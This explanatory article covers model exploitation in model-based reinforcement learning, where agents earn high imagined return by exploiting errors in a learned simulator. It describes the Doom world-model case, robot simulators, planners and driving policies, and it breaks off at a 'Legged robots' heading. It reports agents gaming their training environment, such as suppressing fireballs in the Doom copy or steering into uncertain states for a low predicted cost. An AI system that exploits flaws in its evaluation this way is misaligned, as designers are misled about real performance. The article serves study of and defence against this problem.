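# Policies exploiting errors in their own learned simulators

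## What does it mean to exploit an error in a learned simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Trials on a real machine are slow and wear it out, so many researchers use recorded experience to train a second program, a learned simulator, which predicts how the environment responds to each action. The agent then practises on these predictions. Researchers also call the simulator a dynamics model or a world model, and the approach model-based reinforcement learning. It can greatly reduce the amount of real experience the agent needs. But a simulator learned from limited data is wrong somewhere, and an agent that searches hard for reward inside it may settle on behaviour that earns reward only because of an error and fails in the real environment.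 Researchers call this model exploitation.

### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state s, which for a robot arm might be the angles and velocities of its joints. The agent takes an action a, such as a set of motor voltages. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number, the reward r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a simulator needs only those two inputs.

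A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In recent work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. Running a policy for a while produces a sequence of states and actions, a rollout, and the total reward along a rollout is its return. Most theory discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

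With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Some papers instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Robotics and control papers often minimise a cost rather than maximise a reward, which changes only the sign.

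### The training loop

A learned simulator takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Some simulators predict the reward as well. In other work the designers write the reward function themselves, and only the dynamics come from data. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, set out the plain form of the training loop before proposing changes to it:

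1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add every recorded transition (s, a, s′) to a dataset.
2. Fit the simulator to the whole dataset, by minimising the squared difference between the next state it predicts and the next state on record.
3. Improve the policy inside the simulator. The policy picks an action, the simulator supplies the next state, the policy picks again from there, and so on to the end of an imagined rollout. Adjust the policy to raise the total reward of such rollouts, and repeat until the estimated return stops rising.
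4. Take the new policy back to the real environment, collect more data, and go round again until the policy performs well there.

The third step may include many updates, all made without any contact between the agent and the real environment. Even the signal to stop comes from the simulator. The second step evaluates the simulator on states that earlier policies visited, but the third step uses it on states that the new policy visits.

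The loop is attractive because it needs little real data. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) ran a version of it on a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum. Starting from random control signals, their system learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it after a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. Kurutach and colleagues used about a hundredth of the real data to match the best methods that use no simulator. Both teams had added protections against the simulator's errors, and Kurutach and colleagues found the plain loop highly unstable on their harder tasks.

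In the loop above, the simulator is used only to train the policy, which then acts without it. In model-predictive control, the agent plans with the simulator while acting. At each real step, it runs many candidate action sequences through the simulator, a fixed number of steps ahead, and compares their predicted rewards. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real state that results, and plans again from there. Replanning from real observations keeps the predicted state from drifting ever further from the true one, but the agent can still choose an action because the simulator overestimates the reward it leads to.

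### Two returns and the gap between them

Write J(π) for the real return of a policy, the return it collects on average in the real environment. Write Ĵ(π) for its imagined return, the average when the simulator supplies the next states. The policy, the reward function and the starting states are the same in both, so any difference comes from the simulator. Define the gap as

Δ(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

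The designer wants a high J, but the third step of the loop raises Ĵ, which equals J(π) + Δ(π). That step can therefore succeed either by finding better behaviour or by finding behaviour for which the gap Δ is larger. The second is model exploitation, and the objective does not distinguish it from the first. Kurutach and colleagues write the real return as η(θ) and the simulated return as η̂(θ; φ), where θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the simulator's, so only the simulated return is a function of φ.

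Suppose an agent in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The shortest real route goes around a wall and takes ten moves, so its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The training data contain no attempts to walk into one particular stretch of the wall. In the data, "move right" shifts the agent one square to the right nearly everywhere, and a neural network fitted to them extends this pattern to the square beside that stretch. In the simulator, the agent can therefore pass through the wall and reach the goal in four moves, for a simulated return of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

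Any competent search picks the route through the wall. In the real maze, the agent pushes against the wall forever and gets a return of 0. The gap is 0.73 for this policy and 0 for the route that avoids the wall. Yet the simulator is correct for 187 of its 188 combinations of square and move, an accuracy of 99.5 per cent. Replanning at every step doesn't help as long as the simulator is unchanged, because it predicts a way through the wall each time.

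The simulator can also make the opposite error and predict a wall where the real maze has a passage. Policies that use the passage then look worse than they are, so the search avoids them and the agent takes a longer route. The agent misses a better return, but it hasn't exploited the error, because it collects exactly the return the simulator predicted for the route it took.

The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports experiments on mistakes of both kinds. Its agent, Dyna-Q, stores the last observed outcome of each move in a table and rehearses only moves it has already tried. The table became wrong because the experimenters changed the maze, not because a network generalised badly. In one test, they blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one elsewhere. The agent got no reward for a while as it wandered behind the barrier, then found the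 new opening. In another, they opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path intact, and the agent never found the shortcut.

Acting on an optimistic error therefore produces the data that refute it, which is why the fourth step of the loop matters so much. But each correction requires a failure in the real environment, and on a physical machine the first failure may destroy the machine. The maze also has only 188 entries to correct, whereas a robot's states form a continuum, so there can always be another error after one is corrected.

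### What exploitation is not

Every learned simulator is inaccurate to some degree, but most of its errors are irrelevant to exploitation. An error may lie in a part of the environment that no sensible policy visits, or it may make good behaviour look bad, as the imaginary wall did. Some errors even help. A simulator that smooths over abrupt changes in reward can make the search easier, and the resulting policy may do better in reality than one trained on the exact dynamics. Whether an error can be exploited depends on its direction and on whether the search can reach it, neither of which is measured by an average accuracy score.

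Compounding error is easy to mistake for exploitation. When a simulator runs on its own outputs, a small mistake at one step becomes a faulty input at the next. If each step enlarges the error by a tenth, then after 50 steps it is more than a hundred times its original size. Atkeson, in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found with robots that running a learned model forward in time "often blows up", either because the model was inaccurate or because the machine was unstable and the current policy failed to steady it. Compounding error occurs even when nobody is optimising the policy, and it can lower the imagined return as easily as raise it. Exploitation doesn't require an error to grow, and in the maze a single wrong transition is enough. An experiment can help distinguish the two by measuring the gap between imagined and real returns. If the gap widens as rollouts get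 longer while the policy is frozen, that points to compounding error. Exploitation is suggested when rollout length is fixed and further optimisation makes the imagined return exceed the real one by more and more. In practice the two often occur together, because a long rollout gives the optimiser more predictions whose errors it can exploit.

Agents also learn to exploit bugs in hand-written simulators, such as physics engines and video games. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) places model exploitation in this wider family, alongside robot behaviours that worked in simulation but failed on the real robot, and speedrunners who use glitches to finish video games. In each case, the search finds behaviour that benefits from an error, but the errors have different sources and remedies. A bug in hand-written code stays the same from run to run until a programmer fixes it. A learned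 simulator's errors come from its data and training, tend to occur where data are sparse, and change whenever it is retrained. The remedy is more data or an estimate of where its predictions are unreliable. Speedrunning also differs because the game is the real environment, so the glitch earns real return. In the best-known example of model exploitation, an agent avoids danger by exploiting errors in a learned copy of Doom, but it still has to perform in the original game.

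### How the term arose

The idea of practising on a learned model predates concern about the model's errors. Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, the family of methods that includes Dyna-Q. In Dyna, a single learning process alternates between the world and a learned model of it.

Researchers in robot control had encountered this problem by the mid-1990s. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, simulated a cart that had to travel quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. The model was learned from 50 data points, which a cautious existing controller had gathered with the pole close to upright. A planner that treated the model as exact moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed when it started further out. Schneider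 attributed the failure to the model's best path straying far from the angles and angular velocities in the data. Dropping the pole carried a penalty of one million, so the model presumably predicted no crash on that path. A second planner used the same 50 points but averaged over the model's uncertainty, and it succeeded from 17 units away with a penalty of 12,393. After two more rounds of data collection, the penalty fell to 6,270. In the paper's title, "exploiting" refers to making use of the uncertainty estimates, not to exploiting the model's errors.

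Atkeson gave what may be the clearest early statement of the problem while working with a real robot arm that had to swing up a pendulum. He wrote that the planning process "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". To counter this, he let the plan depart from the model's predictions but penalized it for doing so. The model had no influence and learning failed when the penalty was zero, and planning failed when it was too high. The exact penalty made little difference between 100 and 100,000, and the arm succeeded on its third trial.

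Deisenroth and Rasmussen popularised the name "model bias" for this problem, citing Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997) and work by Schneider, among others. They meant the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough to plan with. Many different curves fit a small set of data points equally well, so a method that selects one of them will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with no sign that they are arbitrary. The name describes the flaw in the model but not how the search uses it. Kurutach and colleagues still used the term in 2018, but they also described policies that exploit regions with too little data, where predictions can be wrong "to the policy's advantage".

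*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits the term "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber, whose 2018 paper contains the Doom case, and to a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. It defines the term formally as a case in which the simulator and the real environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The word can confuse newcomers, because reinforcement learning has long used "exploitation" to mean acting on what the agent has already learned, as opposed to exploring. Designers intend an agent to exploit its model in this older sense, but it also exploits the model in the newer sense whenever the behaviour it settles on owes its imagined return to an error in the model.

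## How did an agent exploit a learned copy of Doom, and why did noise help?

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from a simplified level of the video game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the level, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation from producing fireballs, the only danger in the level. They made such tricks harder to find by making the imitation more random. An agent trained with the best amount of randomness survived longer in the real game than the top entry on the task's public leaderboard.

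### The game and its copy

The level, Take Cover, is a rectangular room. Monsters along the far wall throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute of play. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 episodes.

Ha and Schmidhuber first had an agent act at random for 10,000 episodes and recorded its observations and actions. A random player survives about 210 steps on average, so most of these recordings must be short games that end in death. They used the recordings to train two networks. One compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a code of 64 numbers. The other is the learned simulator, which takes the current code and action and predicts the next code and the probability that the player dies. The simulator is a recurrent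 network, which means it carries a memory from step to step, in this case 1,024 numbers that summarise the game so far.

The policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller, has 1,088 weights, compared with about 1.7 million in the simulator. It has one weight for each input, and its inputs are the 64 numbers of the frame code and the 1,024 numbers of the simulator's memory. The controller multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and moves left, stays or moves right depending on whether the sum is low, middling or high. Ha and Schmidhuber tuned the weights with an evolution strategy, which generates 64 variants of the controller, runs each through 16 imagined episodes, and generates the next 64 variants around the better ones. This search uses only the final scores, so it needs no information about how the simulator works. The controller never played the real game during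 training.

### Fireballs that never arrived

Ha and Schmidhuber describe two exploits. In some imagined episodes, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. In others, a fireball began to form and the controller's movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber report these exploits only as observations, with no count of such episodes and no score in the real game for the controllers that produced them.

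The designers wanted the agent to survive, and the reward matched that goal, but the agent survived only in the learned copy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, therefore classes this case as the exploitation of a flawed environment rather than a flawed objective. It places the case alongside one in which agents playing hide-and-seek surfed on boxes by exploiting a quirk in a hand-written physics simulation.

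Ha and Schmidhuber give two explanations for the exploits. One is that the controller visits states far from the training data. The recordings come from random play, and an agent that dodges well soon reaches situations that random play rarely produced. A full imagined episode is also ten times as long as the average recorded one, so most of it runs past the point where a typical recording stops.

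The other explanation is that the controller reads all 1,024 numbers in the simulator's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. In the copy, whether a monster fires next depends on those numbers, the current frame code and the action. The search can therefore find weights that make the controller respond to early signs of a fireball with movements that steer the memory away from producing one. In the real game, the controller still reads the simulator's memory, but that memory only tracks what appears on the screen, so steering it has no effect on the monsters.

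A designer could hide the memory from the controller, but the agent would lose useful information. Ha and Schmidhuber tested this on a car-racing game, and the controller averaged 906 points with the memory and 632 without it. They trained that controller in the real game and used the network only to supply its inputs. They report no such comparison for Doom, so it is unclear how much access to the memory contributed to the fireball exploits. Such access isn't necessary for exploitation, since Atkeson's pendulum planner exploited a model that had no hidden memory.

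### How temperature changes the copy

Monsters in Take Cover fire at random. A simulator that predicted a single next frame would have to show a monster either firing or not firing, or blend the two into a frame that never occurs in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator instead outputs a weighted mixture of five bell curves (Gaussians), each covering one group of possible next frames. At every step, the program picks one curve at random according to the weights, then draws the next frame code from it.

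A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random these draws are. If the five weights are w₁ to w₅, the program picks the i-th bell curve with a probability proportional to

wᵢ^(1/τ).

The temperature also widens or narrows the bell curves. At τ = 1, the program uses the probabilities the network learned. A higher temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common, and a lower one makes them rarer.

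Suppose there are only two options, and "a fireball appears" has a weight of 1 in 100 at every step. At τ = 1, an episode of 2,100 steps contains about 21 fireballs. At τ = 1.15 and τ = 1.30, it contains about 38 and 60. At τ = 0.5, the chance per step falls to about 1 in 10,000, and most episodes contain none. At τ = 0.1, the chance is around 1 in 10²⁰, so fireballs effectively never appear. Ha and Schmidhuber observed this at τ = 0.1, where the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, because the simulator could not switch to the part of the mixture in which fireballs form.

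The formula also suggests why a higher temperature works against the exploit. Suppose the controller's movements push the fireball's weight down from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. At τ = 1, this nearly eliminates fireballs, but at τ = 1.30 the chance rises to about 8 in 10,000, enough for one or two fireballs in a full episode. The higher temperature multiplies the original weight by less than three but the suppressed weight by more than eight, so it counteracts the controller more strongly the more the controller suppresses fireballs. Wider bell curves also disturb the memory that the controller has to steer.

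Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen (2019), in *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?*, examined what the bell curves represent. They trained five simulators of the same kind on recordings of 2,000 random episodes, then ran them with random actions. New fireballs came disproportionately from one of the five bell curves, but the team found no such pattern for new monsters. They also forced one simulator to use a single bell curve for a whole episode. When that curve was one that produced no explosions, fireballs flew towards the player, then hovered in mid-air or even returned to the monsters. The team had trained no controller, so the simulator could behave this way without any optimisation against it. A controller would only have to find movements that triggered the behaviour.

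### What the temperature experiment found

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread across episodes after the ± sign. The last column, Δ, is the imagined score minus the real one.

| Temperature τ | Imagined score | Real score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
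| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

In the first row, at τ = 0.10, the monsters never fire, so nearly every controller gets a nearly perfect imagined score and the search has almost nothing to select for. The resulting controller is close to arbitrary and doesn't show an agent discovering a clever trick. Its real score is 17 steps below a random policy's, a difference that could easily be chance. A designer who saw only the imagined score of 2,086 out of 2,100 would conclude that training had succeeded.

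The row for τ = 1.00 is closer to the ordinary case of exploitation, because the monsters fire and the controller must act to survive. Its imagined score exceeds its real score by about a third. This excess may come partly from fireball tricks and partly from ordinary inaccuracy, which the experiment can't separate. The real score of 868 still solves the task and is above the best leaderboard entry.

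Three quarters of the improvement came from restoring the randomness that the network had learned from the game, not from adding artificial noise. Between τ = 0.10 and τ = 1.15, the real score rose by 899 steps. Raising the temperature to 1, which restores the learned randomness, accounts for 675 of those steps. The noise added by going from 1.00 to 1.15 accounts for the other 224. With 100 test episodes for each controller, a difference of 224 steps is unlikely to be luck in the testing, but it could reflect luck in the evolutionary search, since Ha and Schmidhuber report no repeated training runs.

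At τ = 1.15, the gap is negative because the copy is harder than the game. Fireballs in the copy fly more erratically, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. A controller that copes with this finds the real game easier. At τ = 1.30, the copy is so hard that the controller learns less, and its score in the real game falls to 753. But it plays more consistently, with a spread of 139 steps instead of 556, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

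None of the figures available during training identifies the best temperature. The controller with the highest imagined score has the lowest real score. Choosing the smallest gap between imagined and real scores would select τ = 1.30, which barely solves the task, and calculating the gap requires real scores anyway. The search set all 1,088 weights inside the copy, but Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature, 1.15, by testing the resulting controllers in the real game. The tests took 500 episodes for the five temperatures. These were easy to run in Doom, but on a robot they would be 500 physical trials, 200 of them with policies no better than random.

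Success doesn't seem to require an extremely precise temperature. Ha's guide to reproducing the experiments, *world models experiments* (2018), uses a temperature of 1.25 and gives an expected score of over 900 in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, describes the temperature as controlling "the tradeoff between realism and exploitability". The table shows both ends of that tradeoff, but for a single game in which the agent has only three moves.

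### Noise in robot simulators

Researchers who evolved robot controllers had studied the same remedy two decades earlier in hand-written simulators. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They wrote equations for its sensors and wheels and set the constants from measurements. They evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or to drive towards a lamp, under three levels of simulated noise: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, for a total of 30 runs.

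The team transferred the networks to the real robot and gave each a mark out of ten for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average marks were 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light-seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The marks were the researchers' own judgements and each average covers only five networks, so small differences mean little, but the measured noise scored highest on both tasks.

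Two of the failures are more informative than the averages. One network, evolved without noise, had the simulated robot turn by exactly ninety degrees each time, so it circled the room without a collision. The real robot never turned by exactly ninety degrees, so its path drifted, and it hit things because the network ignored the sensors on one side. The other failure came from too much noise. A light-seeking network drove forward only when both of its light sensors read above a threshold, but each sensor was barely lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. In simulation, the network exploited the doubled noise, which regularly pushed both readings over the threshold. This seldom happened on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

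In response to the second failure, Jakobi (1997) proposed in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that the simulator should change between trials, in addition to having realistic noise within each one. Noise at the same level in every trial is a dependable feature of the simulator, so a controller can come to depend on it. Jakobi distinguished simulator features that correspond to something real, such as a sensor returning a value between 0 and 13, from arbitrary choices the programmer had to make to complete the program, such as returning 7 every time. He advised varying the realistic features slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers learn to tolerate small inaccuracies, and varying the arbitrary ones so much that no controller can rely on them and still score well consistently.

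Jakobi argued that a simulator built this way could be very crude. His example had two small look-up tables and about 300 lines of code, and it treated most of a T-shaped maze as an endless corridor. The controllers that evolved in it still worked reliably on a real Khepera robot, which had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at the junction. The limit he identified was that with too much variation, the search finds no successful controller. By his standard, the Doom experiment used the weaker kind of noise, because each controller trained at one fixed temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber report no test in which the temperature varied from episode to episode.

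Roboticists now call the stronger kind domain randomisation. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines it as setting up a family of simulators that differ in physical quantities such as mass, friction and sensor noise, and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes this as a way to stop a policy from overfitting to any single simulator. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) applies the idea to learned simulators. It gets many variants from one trained model by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. An ensemble of separately trained simulators also provides variants.

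The method works best when the real environment resembles some member of the family. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a guarantee for this case when the family is finite or varies smoothly. The policy's total loss relative to the best possible policy grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero on long tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real environment is outside the family.

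Choosing the family raises the same difficulty as choosing the temperature. A range that is too narrow may exclude reality, and *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that one that is too wide can itself prevent a successful transfer. Designers typically find the range by trial and error, according to *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020). It proposes automating the search by running policies on the real robot and adjusting the range based on their returns. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) also adjusts the range with real rollouts, but it compares the robot's observed behaviour with the simulation, so it needs no real-world reward measurements.

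### What noise can hide and what it cannot

Noise works against exploits that need precise control. Suppose that sensible behaviour earns an imagined return of 50, while an exploit earns 100 if the robot turns to within half a degree of a right angle, and nothing otherwise. If noise spreads each turn evenly over ten degrees on either side, the exploit succeeds in only one attempt in twenty. Its average return drops to 5, so the search selects the sensible behaviour. But if the exploit works for any turn between 80 and 100 degrees, it still earns 100 despite the noise. The Khepera's exact right-angle turns were an exploit that needed precision. The fireball tricks may have needed it too, since they involved steering a large and sensitive memory.

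Noise in the agent's moves would not correct the error in the earlier maze, an imaginary passage through a wall. The imagined returns were 0.73 for the false route and 0.39 for the real one. If one move in ten failed at random and left the agent where it was, they would fall to about 0.70 and 0.35, and the search would still choose the route through the wall. To remove the false advantage, the designer would have to vary the wall itself, making it solid in some episodes and open in others.

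That requires knowing that the wall is in doubt. In a hand-written simulator, the programmer can at least list the arbitrary choices, although Jakobi considered this the most difficult part of his method. Nobody writes the rules of a learned simulator, so there is no such list. Raising the temperature works without one because it makes every prediction more random, whether it was right or wrong, but this also makes the game less realistic. It also only changes the probabilities of outcomes that the network can already produce. If something never happened in the recordings and the network gives it practically no chance, a temperature of 1.30 won't make it appear in the copy.

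The Doom simulator's rule for death is another possible source of error. The network predicts the probability of death at each step, but the program ends the episode only if that probability exceeds 50 per cent. Ha and Schmidhuber chose this rule because death is rare at any given step and they found the cutoff more stable than drawing at random. An agent can therefore stay indefinitely in a position where the predicted risk is 40 per cent per step. If the prediction is right, that agent would have less than an 8 per cent chance of surviving five steps in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber don't report whether any controller took advantage of this. Temperature affects this source of error only indirectly, because it applies to the next frame and not to the decision about death.

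Even with randomisation, the imagined score doesn't reliably predict the real one. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that a policy optimised on a limited sample of randomised simulators tends to look better on that sample than it really is, even when the errors in their physical settings average out to zero. In the Doom experiment, the extra difficulty at τ = 1.15 more than offset this bias, but a designer can't count on the two effects balancing. Ha and Schmidhuber considered one round of random data sufficient only because the task was simple. For harder tasks, they proposed repeating the training loop with new recordings from the trained agent.

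## What happens when the task is continuous control?

In continuous control, an agent sets quantities that can vary by any amount, such as the torque at a joint or the angle of a steering wheel. The Doom player chose between three moves, whereas a simulated runner with six joints chooses six numbers at every step. The recorded data can cover only a small part of what such an agent might do, so a search has more opportunities to exploit the learned simulator's errors. Researchers have measured the results on simulated bodies, a chemical plant, motorway traffic and legged robots. In nearly all of these experiments, the "real" environment is itself a hand-written simulator or a replay of recordings, so researchers can measure the real return easily and without risking damage from a crash.

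### Two returns that move apart

Kurutach and colleagues found a clear case of exploitation on Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that earns reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. They trained a single neural network as the simulator and improved the policy with an algorithm that limits how far each update can change it. By the end of each round of policy improvement, the policy's return in the learned simulator had risen, but its return in Swimmer itself had fallen. The learned simulator and the rollout length stay fixed within a round, so compounding error alone can't explain why the two returns diverged. The evidence is a graph for one task, with no number given for the size of the gap.

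The usual protection against overfitting is to test on data kept out of training. Kurutach and colleagues set aside a third of their recorded transitions and trained the simulator until its error on that third stopped falling. But those transitions come from earlier policies, so a simulator that predicts them well can still make large errors in the states the new policy visits.

They also considered validating the policy itself, by stopping its training when its imagined return from held-out starting states stopped improving. This helped only partly, because the same simulator calculates that return and tends to repeat its mistakes. In the earlier maze, a simulated agent starting from a new square near the imaginary passage would also walk through the wall and get a high score. Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, instead checks the policy against several separately trained simulators.

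### Plans that work only in the model

Some agents have no trained policy and instead search for a good sequence of actions. One common search method, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. Gradient-based planning differentiates the simulator to calculate how changing each action would change the predicted return, then adjusts all the actions to raise it. Gradient-based planning needs far fewer runs of the simulator, but several experiments suggest it is more prone to exploiting the simulator's errors.

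*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compares planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a neural network's input until it gives the output they want. The first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals. The researchers trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps of operation under conventional controllers, then spent 10,000 gradient steps optimising a 30-hour plan. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, the plant strayed far from its predicted course, and the pressure exceeded the limit.

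Their remedy keeps plans near familiar data. They add noise to short windows of recorded measurements and actions, and train a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove it. This network changes a familiar window very little and an unfamiliar one more. If x is a window of the plan and g(x) is the network's output, the planner maximises

predicted return − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where the sum runs over all windows and α sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers, and the plant stayed close to the predicted course. The simulator and the length of the plan were the same as before. The first plan therefore failed because of what the optimiser had searched for, and not just because 30 hours is a long time to predict.

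Boney and colleagues then compared the two kinds of search on standard simulated bodies. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints, the gradient-based planner's predicted rewards far exceeded the real ones, while CEM showed a smaller discrepancy. On Cartpole, where the only action is a push on a cart, neither planner exploited the model. Having only one number to choose may explain this, but the Cartpole model was also very accurate after a few episodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of actions.

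A longer test on Half-cheetah used models trained for 300 episodes. Without the penalty, the gradient-based planner failed completely because its actions drove the physics engine into unstable states. With the penalty, it earned an average return of 12,796. CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty, but that gain may be noise, because returns varied by about 3,000 either way across only three models, with five episodes each.

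Replanning at every step made the problem worse in these experiments, because each new search started from the previous solution and the optimiser therefore spent more iterations in total on each action. Agents trained with the penalty learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten, probably because a planner that avoids unfamiliar states collects little new data. It is unclear whether the penalty itself is safe from exploitation. Boney and colleagues argue that it is, because the denoising network learns the direction towards familiar data and not a score. But in their experiments the planner also differentiated through that network, so in principle it could find strange windows that the network leaves unchanged.

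More recent simulators have the same weakness. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, used a simulator that predicts a compressed representation of camera images. They measured how much nearer to the goal a plan ended in the simulator than in the environment. On PointMaze, a navigation task, this gap grew as gradient-based planning continued, while the cross-entropy method (CEM) produced almost none with the same simulator. This is strong evidence that gradient-based planning exploited the simulator's errors, since only the search method differed.

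They tried two remedies. The first was to execute the planner's action sequences in the environment, record where they led, and retrain the simulator on the results. The second, which used no new data, was to alter the state and action in each recorded transition slightly, in the direction that most increased the simulator's error, and still train the simulator to predict the recorded next state. The table gives success rates on PointMaze, on a second navigation task called Wall, and on PushT, in which the agent pushes an object into position.

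| Planner and simulator | PointMaze | Wall | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, original simulator | 68 | 80 | 76 |
| Gradient-based, retrained on the planner's trajectories | 88 | 80 | 76 |
| Gradient-based, trained on altered transitions | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| CEM, original simulator | 92 | 82 | 92 |

In the second row, new data from the states the planner visits helped on only one task of three, and even there the gap between model and environment did not shrink. This is surprising, because such data should correct the errors the planner exploits. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the predicted score, which has many small dips where a gradient method can settle. Retraining on the planner's trajectories left those dips in place, while training on altered transitions smoothed many of them out.

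Gradient-based planning doesn't always lead to exploitation. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) take five action sequences proposed by a trained policy, apply one gradient step to each, and replan at every real step. On Acrobot Swingup, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the predicted and actual returns differed little. They credit the short planning horizon and the replanning. The single gradient step seems at least as likely an explanation, since it barely moves the plan away from what the policy would have done, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

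### Driving policies trained on recorded traffic

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) measure both sides of the failure in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*. They trained a simulator on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from Interstate 80, containing 5,596 car trajectories. The simulator predicts the positions of the lanes and surrounding cars, and the policy controls one car's steering and acceleration. Training penalizes the policy for getting close to other cars or overlapping the lane markings. They tested the policy by having it drive one car while every other car repeated its recorded path.

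| Policy | Predicted cost | Model uncertainty | Distance (m) | Reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the driving cost alone | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 | 0% |
| Trained with an added uncertainty cost | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 | 73.5% |
| Constant speed and direction | – | – | 87.3 | 16.2% |
| Human drivers | – | – | 209.4 | 100% |

The policy with the lower predicted cost never reached the end of the road, and it did much worse than a car that took no action. Both trained policies had the same driving objective, so a designer who relied on the predicted cost would have chosen the wrong one. The uncertainty column suggests that this policy got its low predicted cost by steering the simulation into states where the simulator's predictions were close to arbitrary and some happened to give a low cost.

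To calculate the uncertainty cost, Henaff and colleagues repeat each prediction with different random parts of the network switched off and add up the variances of the results. The policy then minimises

Σ (C + λU)

over the steps of an imagined rollout, where C is the driving cost, U the uncertainty and λ the weight on it. They designed U to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. It leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the traffic itself, because other drivers brake and change lanes unpredictably however much data the simulator has. A policy that avoided this second kind would have to avoid other cars' normal behaviour.

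The replayed cars don't brake for the car under test. This limitation probably caused some crashes, but it applied to every policy in the table. Unlike in the ordinary training loop, the training data were also fixed, so the simulator never learned from the failures.

Learned traffic simulators have since become more realistic, but *Beyond Simulation* (2025) finds that a simulator may score high on a standard realism measure and still be a poor place to train a driving policy. This finding is about the measure and doesn't show whether policies exploit the simulator's errors.

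### Legged robots

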